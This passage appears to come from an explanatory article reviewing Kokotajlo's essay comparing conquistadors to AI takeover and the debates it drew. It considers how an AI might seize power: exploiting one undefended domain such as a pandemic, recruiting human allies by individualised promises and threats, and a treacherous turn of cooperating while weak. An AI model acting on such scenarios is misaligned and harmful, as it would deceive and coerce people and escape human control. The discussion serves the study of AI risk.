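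He writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, which overstates his progress. Albuquerque took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca, on the strait that leads towards China, in 1511. His assault on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to other merchants for long.

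Matthew Barnett, the most persistent critic in the comments, objected that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had still won while vastly outnumbered, and that Malacca was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than he had. Another commenter gave more of the credit to sailing technology. The monsoon winds reverse every half year, so local merchants sailed with the wind in regular yearly circuits.

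Barnett's distinction matters because a fortified port needs only a garrison and ships to supply it. Albuquerque did not have to govern a large population inland, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that Albuquerque was not trying to. Albuquerque's campaigns are good evidence that Europeans could beat larger forces without help from disease, but weak evidence that a small force can take over an empire.

### The exchange over disease

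Barnett and a commenter called Lucy.ea8 objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Barnett cited Crosby, Diamond and Charles Mann's book *1493*, and argued that historians agree that Old World diseases were the main reason the American empires fell. He also pointed to Africa, where people were already immune to those diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Even then, they needed quinine against malaria. Kokotajlo replied that the African example helped his case, because if disease had kept Europeans out, their failure there did not show that their technology and experience counted for little.

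Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed mainly about what an epidemic does to a state. Kokotajlo supposed that disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent. An empire that had been 10,000 times stronger than the Spaniards would then still have been 1,000 times stronger, and the Spanish victory would be nearly as surprising. Barnett answered that a civilisation that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command and in effect stops existing. Another commenter suggested that Barnett was describing a loss of 99.9 per cent or more of the empire's power, which would reduce the ratio to 10 to 1 or less.

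Both men used a death toll near the top of the estimates for the whole sixteenth century, not one for the epidemic of 1520. If strength fell in proportion to deaths in that epidemic, which McCaa put at about 30 per cent, the ratio would drop only from 10,000 to 7,000. Barnett was also wrong to think that Old World diseases were already endemic when Cortés arrived. He had a better point about the chain of command, as the deaths of Cuitláhuac and Huayna Capac show.

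Kokotajlo at first partly conceded the point by adding "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. Barnett thought this made the claim almost empty, because it is no surprise that an organised group can take over a society already in complete disarray. He thought the important question was what caused the disarray. Kokotajlo replied that enough disarray is common, since the Spaniards needed local factions willing to join an outsider, and ordinary civil wars and rebellions also produce such factions.

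A reader of the copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum cited Mann's *1493* as evidence that disease weakened the Mexica before Cortés landed. Kokotajlo then read the book and found the claim in a single sentence, while a passage near the end dated the arrival of smallpox to after the Spanish flight from Tenochtitlan. Smallpox did reach the capital after the flight, but it reached the coast earlier. Kokotajlo also noted that the defenders still fought hard in 1521. He later added to the post that he had read "three giant history books" and was taking the caveat back, saying that his original claims were correct.

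He was right that smallpox alone does not explain the conquest, but he should have kept the caveat, which was about disruption in general. Regardless of how many people died of smallpox, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Cortés landed in an empire whose subject towns obeyed mainly from fear.

Barnett also summarized the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research. In the opinion he added to the summary, he repeated that disease had brought down the American empires and said this also helped to explain why the Portuguese took only ports. He concluded that because pandemics can kill very large numbers of people, researchers should consider whether an AI system might use one.

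### What each explanation would imply

If disease decided the conquests, a lead in one domain can be enough for a takeover when the other side has no defence in it. Barnett took this view, with epidemics as the domain, and suggested that even a technologically primitive tribe could take over the world if it alone were immune to a disease that was killing everyone else. An AI system's general ability relative to humans would then be a poor guide to the danger, because one neglected weakness could outweigh everything else. Events in Mexico support this view less well than Barnett thought, since the Mexica held out for about eighty days after the epidemic.

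Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to a combination of several moderate advantages. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that an AI would not need a massive advantage, and that marginal superiority could be pivotal when combined with alliances. On this view, gains in persuasion, cyberwarfare and planning might be dangerous together even if none looked alarming alone. The view also offers some reassurance, because if a conqueror needs all of its advantages, defenders may have to block only one.

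This argument also affects how reassuring slow progress in AI should be. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises both *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of catastrophe from advanced AI by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi argues that both depend on AI rapidly improving itself, becoming superintelligent and turning out to have lethally wrong goals, and checks each step against the record of 2023 to 2025. But Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that an AI might not need to be superintelligent to take over. He thought it could be enough for an AI to exceed the best human minds by as much as they exceed average ones. If so, the lack of an intelligence explosion would be less reassuring than it seems.

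If allies decided the conquests, as Hassig's account of the war suggests, the analogy raises the question of who would cooperate with an AI, and why. One of Kokotajlo's commenters thought the Spanish and their allies had exploited each other, with the Mexica's enemies gaining a new way to defeat Tenochtitlan but losing the power struggle that followed. Another imagined an AI that wrote to everyone on earth individually, with promises and threats based on what they had posted online. The post on competing conquerors stresses that Cortés relied heavily on terror to win allies. It argues that an AI that could easily overpower humans would have no use for cruelty, but that one unsure of winning might.

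Fear of a third party probably mattered at least as much as terror. Tlaxcala, for example, feared the Mexica and stood by Cortés after the Noche Triste. A government that feared a rival country more than it feared its own AI systems might make a similar choice, and would have as much trouble reversing it.

If chance decided the conquests, they show that a small force can take over but are weak evidence of how likely that is. Kokotajlo worried that the conquistadors had simply been lucky, but he compared this worry to a conspiracy theory and did not find it plausible. A commenter on *Stuxnet, Not Skynet*, a post about how AI might disempower humanity, argued more narrowly that the conquistadors had done nothing "magical" to defeat the Aztecs. This counters the view that a takeover would need magic, but using the conquests to forecast one would require knowing how often such attempts fail and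 whether the defenders learn from each one.

### Where the analogy is weak

The peoples of the Americas had lived apart from those of Europe, Asia and Africa for more than ten thousand years, so they had no horses or steel weapons and no immunity to smallpox. AI systems have no such history of separation from humans, who build them and train them on human writing. An AI would therefore lack some of the Spaniards' advantages, but it could start with extensive knowledge of its opponents, which Cortés did not have.

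Nobody planned the smallpox epidemic of 1520, but an AI that meant to use disease would have to cause an epidemic deliberately while people tried to prevent it. The 1520 epidemic is evidence of how much harm a disease can do to people without immunity, but not of how easily anyone could cause an epidemic on purpose.

The cases are also a biased sample, because writers choose Cortés and Pizarro for having succeeded. Kokotajlo tried to answer this objection. On the morning he began writing, he predicted from the two American cases that he would find a similar conqueror elsewhere, looked for one, and found Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of before. But someone who looks for successes will not come across the failures. He also wrote that the conquistadors had few failed attempts, whereas Restall says that more expeditions failed than succeeded. The better argument for Kokotajlo's position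 is that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell, within about fifteen years of each other.

Even the two successes took longer than the famous dates suggest. One commenter, who recommended Restall's work, argued that Spain did not really conquer the Americas as the popular story has it, because most people stayed outside Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo answered that the important date is when effective resistance stops being possible, even if the worst consequences take another century. This definition of a takeover is sensible but hard to apply. In Peru the date was no earlier than Manco Inca's sieges of 1536, four years after Cajamarca, and it may have been later.

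The Mexica and the Incas could not study the Spaniards before they landed. Kokotajlo conceded in the comments that if the Mexica could have watched Spain and Hispaniola unseen for twenty years beforehand, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. People can examine AI systems while building them and compare one system's behaviour with another's, but they may still be deceived. Kokotajlo also saw the conquests as precedents for what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong.

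A commenter offered Japan in the 1850s as a case in which the weaker side was not outwitted. The Western powers' technological lead was probably at least as large as the Spaniards' had been, but Japan modernised its army and economy and stayed independent. The commenter also said, wrongly, that the regime did not change. The shogun's government fell in 1868, though to other Japanese rather than to a foreign power. By then Japan's leaders had known for about 25 years how Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, whereas Atahualpa had heard nothing about Moctezuma.
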